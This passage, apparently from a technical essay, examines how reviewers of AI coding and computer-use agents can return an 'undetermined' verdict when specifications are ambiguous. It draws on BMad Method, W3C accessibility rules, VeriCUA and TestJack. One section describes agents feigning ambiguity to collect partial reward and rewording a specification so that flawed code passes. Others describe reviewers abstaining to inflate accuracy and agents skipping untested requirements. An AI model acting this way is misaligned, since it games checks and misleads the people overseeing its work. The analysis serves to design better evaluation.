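TTCN-3 works the same way. Each component of a test keeps its own verdict, and the test system combines the verdicts as the components finish. A fail overrides an inconclusive, and either one overrides a pass, even a later one. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) uses a similar rule in a method for auditing record systems. The audit checks whether a system treats two records as the same whenever its own declared rules make them the same, and the whole system fails if any one mechanism fails.

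The rule gives the same verdict as the definition of the three verdicts as long as the requirements are independent, meaning that any reading of one can be combined with any reading of another. If the work violates one requirement on every reading, it violates every reading of the whole specification. If no requirement fails but one is undetermined, the reviewer can combine readings of the requirements into one reading of the specification that accepts the work and another that rejects it.

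Sometimes, though, one open question affects several requirements. Suppose the ticket also asks for a function that counts the integers in the expanded range. An agent submits an expander that returns an empty list for "5-1" and a counter that returns 5 for the same input.

| Reading of "5-1" | Expander returns [ ] | Counter returns 5 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | violates | violates | violates |
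| Empty list | satisfies | violates | violates |
| Countdown | violates | satisfies | violates |

Each function is undetermined when judged alone, so the rule gives "undetermined". But no reading accepts both functions together, so the right verdict is fail. The reviewer would ask the author about reversed ranges even though the submission is wrong whatever the answer. The rule can err only by giving "undetermined" to work that should fail. Whenever a requirement is undetermined, at least one reading rejects the work, so the rule never gives "undetermined" to work that should pass. If the individual verdicts are right, its passes and fails are right too. A reviewer can catch the remaining errors by grouping the requirements that depend on the same open question and judging them together under each reading.

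A combined fail can also hide useful information. A TTCN-3 test may store a reason with its verdict, but if a fail replaces an inconclusive, the new reason replaces the old one. A reviewer that worked like this would report the broken "2-5" and drop the question about "5-1". The author would hear about the reversed range only after the agent had fixed the bug and resubmitted. The reviewer should therefore check the rest of its list after the first fail and attach every open question to the verdict.

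An empty list of requirements needs its own rule, because a reviewer with nothing to check will find no violations and might return a pass. In TTCN-3, the verdict stays at "none" until a component sets it. Liu and colleagues require that an empty set of obligations never produce a pass. A milder form of this risk arises whenever a rule miner sets requirements aside. Even if the auditor finds that the code satisfies all the remaining rules, the combined verdict must include the items on the defect list, most of which will be undetermined.

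A combined pass covers only the requirements that the reviewer extracted, so a requirement missed in the splitting can overturn it. Similarly, Case notes that an audit can't prove from its own list of mechanisms that the list is complete, but one omitted mechanism that breaks the declared rules is enough to show that it isn't.

### Why undetermined is not conformance

Many tools that receive a verdict accept only two values, so a blocked test can end up recorded as a pass. In an example from the Ant Group study, a test asked a payment terminal to display a QR code and then took a screenshot, which was supposed to show the code. The recorded check confirmed only that the screenshot had been taken. The saved result gives the original status as "blocked" and the final status as "pass", with a flag for human review.

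Liu and colleagues fairly point out that this acceptance is qualified, since the full record includes the flag. But a script that counts passes will read only the status. The screenshot shows the terminal's menu and no QR code. The requirement was clear and the evidence was on file, so a reviewer that had looked at the screenshot could have returned a fail.

An inconclusive result can also be treated as a pass by accident. Puschmann describes a faulty logger for TTCN-3 results that left out the outcome of any inconclusive test. The report format showed only what had gone wrong, so such a test could look successful.

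Case gives the most general reason for keeping undetermined verdicts separate from passes. An indeterminate audit has the same standing as no audit, and it often happens because privacy rules, trade secrets or access restrictions keep the auditor from looking. If a report grouped indeterminate systems with passing ones, a system that nobody could examine would appear to conform. With specifications, this grouping would benefit the people responsible for vague text. An author who never defined "not in use", for example, would see a clean report. Merging the verdicts afterwards would make the review lenient even if the reviewer had searched carefully for readings.

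Counting undetermined verdicts as fails has drawbacks too, though some testers prefer it. Osmocom, an open-source project for mobile-network software, replaced the inconclusive verdict with a fail in its TTCN-3 tests, in a change titled *don't use setverdict(inconc) anymore. Use 'fail' at all times*. Some of the affected tests time out while waiting for a particular message. If the standard requires the equipment to send that message, failing to send it is a fault and the change is an improvement. The change also can't make a faulty product look sound. When the specification has a gap, however, it brings back the strict policy and its false alarms.

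## Where an undetermined verdict goes

When a reviewer returns "undetermined" on "5-1", somebody still has to decide what the function should do with a reversed range. Until then, the team can either hold the function back or ship it with the question open. Whoever decides can add the answer to the ticket or apply it only to this case.

The ticket's author is the obvious person to ask, since false alarms and missed defects are defined as verdicts the author would dispute. But authors often write down rules that someone else decides. A developer can write a ticket about refunds without having any say over the company's refund policy. In Anthropic's *requirements and design*, part of a playbook for software teams, the product owner settles each flagged concern in a specification with whoever owns the relevant policy before engineers see the specification.

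When an agent drafted the specification from a shorter human request, it can repair its draft if the request contains the answer. If the request doesn't, the agent would be making a decision that belongs to the person who wrote the request.

Two small tools for running coding agents handle a person's answer differently. In pipemason's *handling escalations*, a run stays paused until someone deals with the cause, for example by clarifying the specification, and it pauses again if the same condition still holds. In snodo's *003 escalate halt resolve resume*, a person who decides to proceed lets the run skip its check once, and the tool then discards the decision. A single-use answer suits an exception, such as waiving a check for tonight's release, but not a general rule such as "a reversed range raises an error", because the same question will come up again with the next function.

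### The review loop in BMad Method

BMad Method is an open-source framework in which AI agents plan, write and review a change to a program. A human first approves a short statement of intent, which only the human may change afterwards. A model then writes the rest of the specification, including tasks and acceptance criteria.

The project's instruction file for reviews, *Step 4*, calls for three reviewers that have not seen the earlier conversation. One sees only the changed code. Another can also read the rest of the project. An "acceptance auditor" gets the specification as well and checks the change against it. An answer that the human gave only in chat would therefore not reach any of them.

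The agent running the review then removes duplicates and sorts the findings into five categories.

| Category | What the finding is about | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| intent_gap | The approved intent is incomplete, so the specification can't settle the point | Reverts the code and asks the human, then plans, codes and reviews again |
| bad_spec | The model-written part of the specification should have prevented the problem | Reverts the code, amends that part and regenerates the code |
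| patch | A small bug in this change | Fixes it |
| defer | An older problem that the change didn't cause | Logs it for later |
| reject | Noise | Drops it |

The instructions allow the agent to infer what the human meant, and carry on without asking, only if there is exactly one possible reading (in the earlier notation, if R has one member).

Suppose the approved intent is to expand compact ranges, and neither the intent nor the acceptance criteria mention reversed ranges. That is an intent gap, so the question goes to the human. If the human had approved a sentence requiring an error for reversed ranges and the model had left it out of the acceptance criteria, the finding would be a bad specification, and the agent could restore the rule without asking anyone.

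The "bad_spec" label applies to gaps in the specification and also to code that plainly departs from it, on the theory that clearer text would have prevented the mistake. When in doubt, the agent should choose "bad_spec" over "patch". BMad Method's *Build* explains that if the specification was weak, editing the code is the wrong fix, so the correction should start at the layer where the fault arose.

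Before reverting the code, the agent notes what worked and must be kept. It also adds a change log entry that records the finding, the amendment and the bad state the amendment avoids. Later amendments must respect earlier entries. Otherwise, one round could add a requirement to satisfy one reviewer and the next could remove it to satisfy another.

If the work returns to an earlier stage more than five times, the run halts and the human takes over. This limit is useful when the agent mistakes a problem only the human can resolve for one it can fix itself, since rewriting the derived text can't supply a decision the human never made. BMad Method's *Review a Change* offers a similar rule of thumb: substantial findings on a third review usually point to a weak specification, a contradiction or ambiguous rules.

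According to BMad Method's *Autonomous Development Loops*, an unattended run that hits an intent gap ends with the status "blocked". If the gap turns up during review, the agent saves the attempted change as a file before reverting the code. The file shows the human how the agent interpreted the intent. If that interpretation was right, they can reapply the change and resume at the review stage instead of starting over. This is a good way to make questions easier to answer, because many people can judge a working example more readily than an abstract question about ranges. Each run handles a single piece of work, so whoever coordinates the runs can start another while the first one waits.

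The sorting is the weak point. If an agent classifies an intent gap as "bad_spec", it writes its own guess into the specification, and the next round of reviewers will treat that guess as a requirement. Freezing the approved intent doesn't prevent this, because the guess is added outside the frozen text. *Build* concedes that triage will sometimes be imperfect, but accepts some misjudged findings as better than sending the human thousands of trivial ones. Newer versions of the framework try to catch intent gaps sooner. In BMad Method's *Build a Change*, the agent lists them as open questions for the human to answer before approving a plan.

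### Listing the readings and leaving the choice to the author

An agent that looks for ambiguities doesn't have to decide what to do about them. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to a benchmark of 72 tasks in which coding agents implement the rules of a game, such as how a character climbs steps. Agents built most of each task, and humans decided which tasks to admit.

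For tasks set in real projects, the review instructions require an ambiguity check. A separate agent with read-only access lists the places where the specification allows more than one reading, without judging them. The list goes to the task's author, who corrects the text if the ambiguity is a defect. If the solver is supposed to find the answer by reading the project, the author leaves the text alone and records that decision.

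A reviewer could not easily make that distinction on its own, because these tasks omit things on purpose. In one task, the agent has to rebuild a character's movement from a brief that explicitly leaves the expected behaviour unspecified, so the agent must work it out from the surrounding code. A reviewer with only the brief would find many gaps. Che and colleagues therefore limit the check to how the game calls the agent's code and to the few rules that appear nowhere in the project. They don't count a detail as ambiguous if the agent can find it in the code.

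Their other rules also require decisions to be recorded. To test the automated judge, the builders remove one capability at a time from a correct solution and check that the judge detects the omission. When it doesn't, they must either add the missing check or record why the specification allows the omission. The judge may never rely on a rule that only the author knows. For the range ticket, this would mean the author can't just tell the reviewer to fail the empty list, but has to put the rule where the agent writing the code can read it.

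### "Cannot tell" in accessibility testing

Web accessibility testers have long used a verdict of this kind. They check pages against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a standard published by the W3C consortium for making websites usable by people with disabilities. Software can do part of this work, but W3C's *Understanding Test Rules for WCAG Success Criteria* notes that a full check typically needs human testers too.

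W3C's *Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format 1.1* sets out how to write test rules for such standards and defines five outcomes: passed, failed, inapplicable, untested and "cantTell". The last means the tester could not fully determine whether the rule applies or whether the page meets it. For example, a tool may find every image on a page but need a person to judge whether the descriptions fit. If one check produces several outcomes for the same example, "failed" takes precedence over "cantTell", and "cantTell" over "passed", as in the rule for combining verdicts.

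Most undetermined verdicts do not come from gaps in the specification. Under the W3C format, every part of a page that a rule covers either passes or fails, and "cantTell" records that the tester did not determine which. The question therefore goes to another tester rather than to the people who wrote the guidelines.

When the guidelines have a real gap, W3C instead requires whoever writes a test rule to document the interpretation it uses. For instance, the guidelines treat text and non-text content differently but don't make it obvious which of the two an emoji is. Once the rule writer has decided, testers apply that decision to every page they test with the rule, so they don't have to settle it each time. But the rule writer need not be an author of the guidelines, and nothing in the format stops two rule writers from choosing opposite interpretations. If they do, the documentation shows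 the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

Deque's widely used testing engine, axe-core, labels uncertain results "incomplete" or "needs review". *Needs Review vs Incomplete* explains that both labels mean the engine could not determine with complete certainty that something was a violation. Deque aims for zero false positives, so it keeps these results separate from confirmed violations. Many checks can return either a failure or "needs review", including the first entry in Deque University's *List of Axe HTML 4.13 rules*, which requires alternative text for the clickable areas of an image.

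There is no good figure for how often this happens. According to Deque's *axe-core* documentation, the engine automatically finds 57% of WCAG issues on average. The remaining 43% is not the rate of "needs review", because it presumably includes issues the engine misses entirely, and because some items it flags for review will turn out to be fine.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking a person is worthwhile only if the loss from asking, E, is smaller than the expected loss from guessing. E includes the time to write and answer the question and any harm from the delay. As before, p is the chance that the author would accept the work, F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a missed defect. We assume for now that the author always gives the right answer.

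The expected cost of guessing is still pF for a fail and (1 − p)M for a pass, so the reviewer should escalate only if E is below both:

E < pF and E < (1 − p)M

Solving each condition for p gives the range in which asking pays:

E/F < p < 1 − E/M

Suppose a question takes up 10 minutes, a false alarm 20 and a missed defect 120. The lower limit is 10/20, or 0.5. The upper limit is 1 − 10/120, or about 0.92.

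| Chance the author would accept the work | Expected cost of failing it | Expected cost of passing it | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 min | 84 min | 10 min | Fail |
| 0.50 | 10 min | 60 min | 10 min | Fail or ask |
| 0.70 | 14 min | 36 min | 10 min | Ask |
| 0.86 | 17 min | 17 min | 10 min | Ask |
| 0.95 | 19 min | 6 min | 10 min | Pass |

Asking the author helps most when the probability that the work is what the author wants is about 0.86. Passing and failing the work then carry equal expected harm, because a missed defect is six times as bad as a false alarm here. At 0.5 the reviewer is least sure what the author wants, but failing the work is an easy choice because a missed defect is so much worse.

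The range exists only when E, the time asking takes, is less than FM/(F + M), which is about 17 minutes in this example. That limit is always lower than F, however large M is. So even for code that moves money, a question that takes more time than a false alarm isn't worth asking, because the reviewer can fail the work instead.

This argument for the strict policy assumes that a false alarm happens only once. If the three readings of "5-1" are equally likely, p is one third, and failing the function has an expected loss of 6.7 minutes, less than the 10 minutes a question takes. But the agent learns nothing about reversed ranges from the fail, so it has to write the next version with the same gap in the ticket. If the reviewer fails that version too, the expected loss rises to 13.3 minutes. A strict reviewer would keep failing new versions until somebody changed the ticket.

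BMad Method's *Review a Change* states that ten seconds of human attention costs more than ten minutes of computing, and that a bug that reaches production costs at least a hundred times as much as one caught in development. It gives no data for either claim. If the first is right, though, a question that takes a person more than 20 seconds costs more than 20 minutes of an agent's rework. By the one-off calculation, the framework should almost never ask a human anything, but it asks about intent gaps because no amount of rework can close them.

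Writing the answer down, by contrast, strengthens the case for asking. If five agents attempt the range ticket and all run into the same gap, one 10-minute answer in the ticket works out to 2 minutes per function. Asking is then worthwhile for any p between 0.1 and about 0.98. If the answer settles only one case, asking takes the full 10 minutes per function.

Reviewers can't measure p, but in this example they only need to judge whether the work is probably, though not almost certainly, acceptable. Whoever sets up the review has to supply the three costs.

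### Busy people and authors who don't know

Escalation relies on somebody having time to answer. Thirty ten-minute questions a day take five hours, and the delay that counts towards E grows with the queue. Once E exceeds about 17 minutes in the example, the reviewer would do better to guess. People under that pressure may also approve whatever the agent proposes without reading it, and the record will still show their approval as a human decision.

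Sending the question to the wrong person causes a similar problem. *BMad Loop, Explained* (Boguslavski, 2026) describes a tool that feeds planned work to BMad Method's agents without supervision. In one run, the tool stopped over a branch name, a feature that needed a capability the specification never mentioned, and a gap in what the system returned to other services. A developer can choose a branch name, but the missing capability was a question for a product manager, and the gap was probably one for a security or architecture team. All three questions went to the developer running the tool. Boguslavski writes for Port, which sells a platform for routing such questions, so the proposed solution deserves some scepticism. The complaint is still fair, because a developer who doesn't own the decision has to either guess or find the person who does.

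The cost rule can allow for people who don't know the answer. Let q be the chance that the person can settle the question, and let L be the cheaper of the two guesses, whichever of pF and (1 − p)M is smaller. If the person can't answer, the reviewer has spent E and still has to guess, so the expected cost of asking is E + (1 − q)L. That is less than L only if

E < qL

With the same costs, asking is never worthwhile if q is below about 0.58. If three in five questions get an answer, the range in which asking is worthwhile shrinks from 0.5–0.92 to about 0.83–0.86. Finding the right person can therefore matter more than making the question quicker to answer.

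An author who has never thought about reversed ranges can still answer, because they only have to choose a behaviour, not discover a fact. A question that lists the three behaviours makes choosing easy, and the author can also write that any result will do. But if the answer depends on something outside the author's control, such as a tax rule, a guess is worse than "I don't know", because later reviewers will enforce the guess once it is in the specification. Recording who gave the answer and on what grounds at least lets someone trace the mistake.

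### Who gains from declaring ambiguity

If undetermined work ships before anyone answers the question about the specification, the verdict works as a provisional pass. An agent whose function would otherwise fail review then has a reason to argue that the ticket is unclear, which is the evasion that strict reviewers worry about.

Blocking the work removes most of that advantage. In BMad Method, when there is an intent gap, the framework reverts the agent's change before the human answers. But blocking is not enough if the verdicts also determine the agent's training reward. If the reward is 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail and 0.5 for an undetermined verdict, an agent gains by claiming ambiguity whenever it thinks its work has less than an even chance of passing. The trainer can avoid this by withholding the reward until the author has answered and then basing it on the final verdict, so that claiming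 ambiguity only delays the reward.

The agent that drafts the specification poses a different risk, since it could reword an unclear requirement so that the existing code satisfies it. BMad Method guards against this by making the agent regenerate the code after amending the specification. The change log also lets a human see what the agent changed and why.

Reviewers can overuse the verdict too. If a team counts only wrongful passes and wrongful fails, a reviewer that always answers "undetermined" has a perfect record. The W3C format partly guards against this. It grades tools on examples with known outcomes, and a check that returns only "cantTell" or "untested" earns neither of the two grades, "consistent" and "partially consistent". But a check can still earn "consistent" if it correctly fails one example and answers "cantTell" on all the others, provided that it reports the right accessibility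 requirements.

A better defence is to count how often the author replies that the specification already answered the question. This requires a record of each question and the reason for asking it. *Step 4* had the agent drop noise silently, so nobody could later check whether a dismissed finding had been a real gap. The project's review now logs a verdict and evidence for every finding, according to NewReleases' *github bmad-code-org/BMAD-METHOD v6.12.0*.

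Blocking also gives people a reason to suppress the verdict. A team that wants its overnight run to finish will find each stop annoying, and BMad Loop has a setting that turns off its approval gates so everything runs unattended. *Review a Change* is less drastic, but it offers its "decision needed" category, for ambiguous choices that require a human, only if the reviewers have a specification. Without one, the agent must treat such a finding as a bug to fix or a problem to postpone, and if it fixes the code, it picks an interpretation without asking anyone.

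## What a third verdict does to pass rates, false alarms and missed defects

Suppose a team reviews 200 submissions. Of these, 120 satisfy every admissible reading of their specifications, 40 violate every reading, and 40 satisfy some readings but violate others. Assume for now that the reviewer sorts them all correctly, so the only question is what to do with the last 40.

The same 200 submissions from agents can produce different pass rates, depending on the reviewer and on how the team reports the results. A strict reviewer passes 120 of them, or 60%. A lenient reviewer passes 160, or 80%. A reviewer with a third verdict passes 60%, fails 20% and returns "undetermined" on 20%. If the team reports only the cases this reviewer decided, the pass rate is 120 out of 160, or 75%.

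Now suppose the authors look at the 40 open cases and accept 25 of them. That makes 145 acceptable submissions and 55 unacceptable ones.

| Reviewer | Acceptable work failed | Unacceptable work passed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 of 145 (17%) | 0 of 55 | 175 of 200 (87.5%) |
| Lenient | 0 of 145 | 15 of 55 (27%) | 185 of 200 (92.5%) |
| With "undetermined" | 0 of 145 | 0 of 55 | 160 of 160 decided (100%), or 160 of all 200 (80%) |

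The lenient reviewer makes fewer mistakes here, but its mistakes are missed defects. The strict reviewer does less harm overall if one missed defect does more harm than about 1.7 false alarms (25/15). The third verdict avoids both kinds of mistake but requires asking 40 questions.

### Why the strict and lenient rates are bounds

Let P, F and U be the numbers of pass, fail and undetermined verdicts, and N their total. Failing every undetermined case gives a pass rate of P/N, and passing every one gives (P + U)/N. Any other way of settling them gives a rate in between. As long as the definite verdicts are right, the share of work that the authors finally accept is also in this range. In the example, they accept 145 out of 200, or 72.5%.

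The bounds differ by U/N, so a team that reports the undetermined share also tells readers how far the pass rate could still move. This matters when comparing agents. If a second agent has 66% of its work passed and 8% undetermined, its range is 66% to 74%, which lies inside the first agent's range of 60% to 80%. Nobody can rank the two until the specification's authors have answered the open questions.

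The pass rate among decided cases also always falls between the bounds, and here it is 75%. It equals the final rate only if the authors accept undetermined work at that same rate. They accepted 25 of the 40 undetermined cases, and a match would have required 30.

### What to divide by

Error rates are harder to read than pass rates once a reviewer can abstain. Suppose the reviewer now makes some mistakes, and wrongly fails 10 of the 120 submissions that satisfy every reading. Of the 145 acceptable submissions, it has passed 110, failed 10 and left 25 undetermined. Its false-alarm rate is then one of the following:

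- 10 out of 120, or 8.3%, if we leave out the undetermined cases;
- 10 out of 145, or 6.9%, if we keep them in the denominator but don't count them as errors;
- 35 out of 145, or 24.1%, if we count them as fails.

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018), a theoretical paper on classifiers that may defer a case, calls rates like the 8.3% conditional and rates like the 6.9% unconditional. The unconditional rate in effect counts a deferral as a correct answer. The conditional rate counts it as neither good nor bad, which the paper points out is also a value judgement.

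Some benchmarks are harsher on undecided cases. *Veritas* (2026), which compares systems that write checkers for agents' tasks, uses a score that penalizes a missing verdict as much as a wrong one. In one comparison, four rival systems each left between 34 and 57 candidates without a verdict, while Veritas left 7, so some of the difference in scores comes from how often each system returned a verdict. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing medical reasoning, allows yes, no and two indeterminate verdicts, one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. It gives credit for an abstention only if the reference verdict is the same kind of abstention.

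A rule like that is useful because a reviewer can raise its accuracy on decided cases by dropping the hard ones. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges 144, or 90%, of the 160 submissions in the batch that the specifications settle. If it learns to answer "undetermined" on 20 of these, 12 of which it would have got wrong, it decides 140 cases and gets 136 right. Its accuracy on decided cases rises to 97%, but it gives eight fewer correct verdicts and sends the authors 20 questions that the specifications already answer.

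The human labels used to score reviewers can also hide undetermined cases. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study rating tasks in which a rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but must pick one. People and models can agree about which answers are reasonable and still pick differently. If human raters passed 25 of the 40 open submissions and a strict reviewer failed them all, their verdicts would match on only 87.5% of the batch, even if they agreed about what every specification allows. In an experiment on rating toxic comments with five commercial models, the usual way of choosing a judge picked one that performed 34% worse than the judge chosen after allowing for such cases. One fix Guerdan and colleagues describe is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

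### The risk-coverage curve

Results for a reviewer that can return "undetermined" have to include both coverage, the share of cases the reviewer decides, and risk, the error rate among those cases. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives this pair as the standard description of any procedure that may decline to decide. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the reviewer becomes more willing to decide.

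In the original batch, where the reviewer sorts everything correctly, it can decide 80% of the submissions at zero risk. If it also passes a random half of the 40 open submissions, it decides 180 with 7.5 expected errors, a risk of 4.2%. If it passes all 40, coverage is 100% and the risk is 15 out of 200, or 7.5%.

A current method lets the user choose a point on the curve. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had language models judge whether answers to factual questions were correct, without showing them the reference answers. For each verdict they computed an uncertainty score U from the probabilities the model gave to the possible verdicts. The score is low when nearly all the probability is on one of them. The system accepts a verdict only if U is at most some threshold t, and the risk is then

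R(t) = Pr(the verdict is wrong | U ≤ t).

To choose t, the method uses questions with known answers and counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them at each threshold. The error rate in a small sample can be low by chance, so the method uses an upper confidence bound on that rate. For example, 10 errors in 200 accepted verdicts is a rate of 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 8%, so that threshold does not meet a 5% target. The method picks the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the bound under the target. When the judge's uncertainty is too high, the system searches the web and runs the judge again, with a separate threshold for the second attempt. If the uncertainty is still too high, the system abstains.

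The table shows the coverage that one judge, Qwen3-14B, reached on answers written by a smaller model.

| Permitted error rate | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, a harder question set | 2% | 26% | 64% | 86% | 100% |

The measured error rates stayed at or below the target for every judge and question set. The guarantee holds only for thresholds fixed in advance, but the main results use the best pair found by a search. Badshah and colleagues also report a more cautious version that corrects for the search.

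At a permitted error rate of 20%, web search raised this judge's coverage on HotpotQA from 35% to 86%. Search helped because the questions had answers that the judge lacked or had low confidence in. It wouldn't settle what the author of the range ticket wants for "5-1", because that isn't recorded anywhere on the web.

The uncertainty score would be a poor detector of specification gaps for a related reason. It measures the judge's own doubt, so a reviewer that assumes a reversed range must raise an error will have a low score, and the system will accept its verdict. Calibrating against the authors' real decisions would expose such errors, but the method's only remedy is a lower threshold, which makes the reviewer abstain on other cases as well.

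When someone else decides the cases a reviewer declines, the error rate of the whole system matters more than the reviewer's own. If the authors settle all 40 open cases correctly, all 200 submissions get the right verdict. If they get 4 of the 40 wrong, the final error rate is 2%, even though the reviewer made no mistakes.

### Coverage and errors in VeriCUA

Some of the best recent figures on reviewers that may abstain come from studies of agents that operate a computer through its screen. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reviewer that turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements and, once the agent has stopped, inspects the screen, files and databases. The reviewer passes a run if it finds evidence that every mandatory requirement was met, and fails it if two separate checks show that one was not. It abstains in all other cases, and also when repeated reviews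 of the same run reach opposite verdicts.

The reviewer that can abstain was compared with two that always decide pass or fail. One is a model that sees only the instruction and the last screenshot, and the other is a checking program that a model writes for the task and runs once. An abstention counts as a fail in the columns for successful runs passed and overall accuracy.

| Test environment and reviewer | Failed runs passed | Successful runs passed | Overall accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on decided runs |
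|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld: screenshot judge | 15.4% | 69.7% | 78.4% | 100% | 78.4% |
| AndroidWorld: checking program | 16.9% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 100% | 82.4% |
| AndroidWorld: VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld: screenshot judge | 27.9% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 100% | 73.4% |
| OSWorld: checking program | 25.9% | 78.1% | 75.9% | 100% | 75.9% |
| OSWorld: VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% |
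| ScienceBoard: screenshot judge | 24.8% | 60.0% | 71.6% | 100% | 71.6% |
| ScienceBoard: checking program | 21.7% | 72.5% | 76.9% | 100% | 76.9% |
| ScienceBoard: VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA misses far fewer defects than either alternative. But on OSWorld and ScienceBoard, it passes fewer successful runs than the checking program does, almost entirely because abstentions count as fails.

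The OSWorld counts here are approximate because they are reconstructed from the published rates. The agent succeeded in 160 of 361 runs. VeriCUA passed 114 of these, wrongly failed about 4 and abstained on about 42. The binary count treats abstentions as fails, which gives a false-alarm rate of 28.7%, but VeriCUA returned "fail" on only 2.5% of the successful runs. It also abstained on about 37 of the 201 failed runs, so an abstention was almost no indication of whether the run had succeeded. On ScienceBoard, abstentions likewise account for most of the successful runs that VeriCUA didn't pass (13 of 16).

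Whether the binary count is fair depends on how the verdicts are used. Sun and colleagues want to select successful runs as training data, where discarding a successful run matters little but including a bad one does harm. If the same verdicts decided whether an agent had to redo its work, the 42 abstentions would lead to 42 needless repairs.

Sun and colleagues do not report how many abstentions came from the wording of the task. They name two causes, insufficient evidence and conflicting reviews, and their prompts make a third unlikely. The model that writes the requirements must read the instruction strictly, so that "take one video" means exactly one new video, and must not add anything the instruction doesn't imply. If the instruction has more than one reading, the model has normally picked one before the inspection begins.

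An experiment on AndroidWorld suggests that the main obstacle to a decision was missing evidence rather than an unclear specification. When VeriCUA could see only the screen, it gave a pass or fail verdict on 45% of the runs. When it could also read files and databases, that rose to 82%, and the share of successful runs it passed rose from 57.6% to 87.9%. It wrongly passed three runs in each condition.

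A reviewer can also miss few defects without a third verdict. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that judges each run as either a success or a failure. They report that it wrongly passed between 1% and 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for one earlier reviewer and at least 45% for another. Part of the improvement may come from its newer underlying model. They also found that models writing lists of criteria often invented requirements the task never stated, and they changed the procedure to prevent this. When the user's wording leaves a choice open, their reviewer judges the run by the user's main intent, so it accepts a restaurant booking on any platform unless the user named one.

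### Ambiguous requirements in TestJack

*TestJack* comes closer to specification gaps, because it has an explicit rule for requirements that the text only implies. It re-examines coding agents' submissions that have already passed a benchmark's tests. An agent reads the task description, looks for requirements that the submission may have missed and writes new tests for them. A new test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and a second agent agrees that the description calls for the behaviour being tested.

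This audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions. The success rate across all attempts, including those that had failed the original tests, fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

If the audit can quote a clause stating the requirement, a submission that breaks it is at fault. If the requirement is only implied, TestJack checks the other models' submissions. It calls a model a skipper if most of that model's passing submissions fail the new test. When more than half of the models are skippers, TestJack treats the requirement as ambiguous, attributes the failure to the task description and does not reject any submission for breaking it.

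By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, or 26%, had at least one ambiguous requirement, although their authors had written the descriptions from scratch. One task asks for a flag called is_following_end in a text-display component, to record whether the view is following new entries. The description doesn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. It could be true because the view is at the end, or false because the view won't follow new entries. The reference solution returns false, but all 30 audited submissions returned true. The benchmark's tests don't check this case.

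A strict reviewer would fail all 30, while one with a third verdict would ask the author. TestJack reports the fault in the description but keeps the original pass, so it scores the success rate leniently.

TestJack's majority rule is a practical substitute for deciding which readings a text allows, but it can mistake a clear requirement for an ambiguous one, or the reverse. The paper concedes that models may share a misreading, or may understand an implied requirement but skip it because benchmarks give no credit for untested work. In both cases, TestJack classes a clear requirement as ambiguous. If most models instead happen to guess what the author wanted, TestJack rejects the minority that chose another reading, even if the text allows it.

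Ambiguity matters even more in TestJack's cheaper version, which audits only a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on the rest. On DeepSWE it rejected 1,822 submissions, while the full audit rejected 1,240 and agreed with only 49.5% of the cheaper version's rejections. The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to underspecified descriptions, though it gives no count. This is plausible because a test that enforces one reading will reject every submission that took another. However, the 49.5% measures agreement between two automated audits, and nobody has checked how many of the extra rejections the task authors would support.

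The measured success rate depends a good deal on which audit is used. It is 45.7% under DeepSWE's original tests. The full audit reduces it to 25.8%, and applying all the cheaper audit's rejections would reduce it to about 16.5%.

### Relabelling 150 failed runs

The reference labels behind such figures can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues report that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false passes on OSWorld were successful runs that the benchmark's own checker had failed by mistake.

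In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the agents' recorded reasoning, actions and screenshots to re-sort 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures.

| New label | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent really failed | 122 | 81.3% |
| The agent succeeded and the benchmark's checker was wrong | 16 | 10.7% |
| The task itself was broken | 7 | 4.7% |
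| Unclear | 5 | 3.3% |

Dong and colleagues report that 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong, counting both checkers' mistakes and broken tasks. This assumes the benchmarks were right about the five unclear runs. If they were wrong about all five, the figure would be 18.7%, and excluding the five gives 15.9%. The unclear label therefore makes little difference here. The small sample creates more uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0% around the reported figure.

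The choice of annotator also affects the share of runs considered wrongly scored. Two models and two groups of people labelled the same 104 runs, which included every run on which the models had disagreed. That share ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

In this study, "unclear" means that the surviving record was too poor to settle the verdict. The study counts impossible instructions as broken tasks, along with dead search engines and missing hardware. One task, for example, asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. The study has no separate label for an instruction with two reasonable readings, so annotators would have had to call the run a success or a failure. The five unclear runs therefore can't be used to estimate how often specifications leave a verdict open.

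The available evidence affected the other labels too. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. The number of checker mistakes they found fell from 14 to 8 and from 10 to 6, respectively. Because every run in the sample had failed, the study can't measure missed defects. The 10.7% is a share of fail verdicts, not a false-alarm rate, which would require the number of successful runs that the benchmarks passed.

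### Changing only the third verdict

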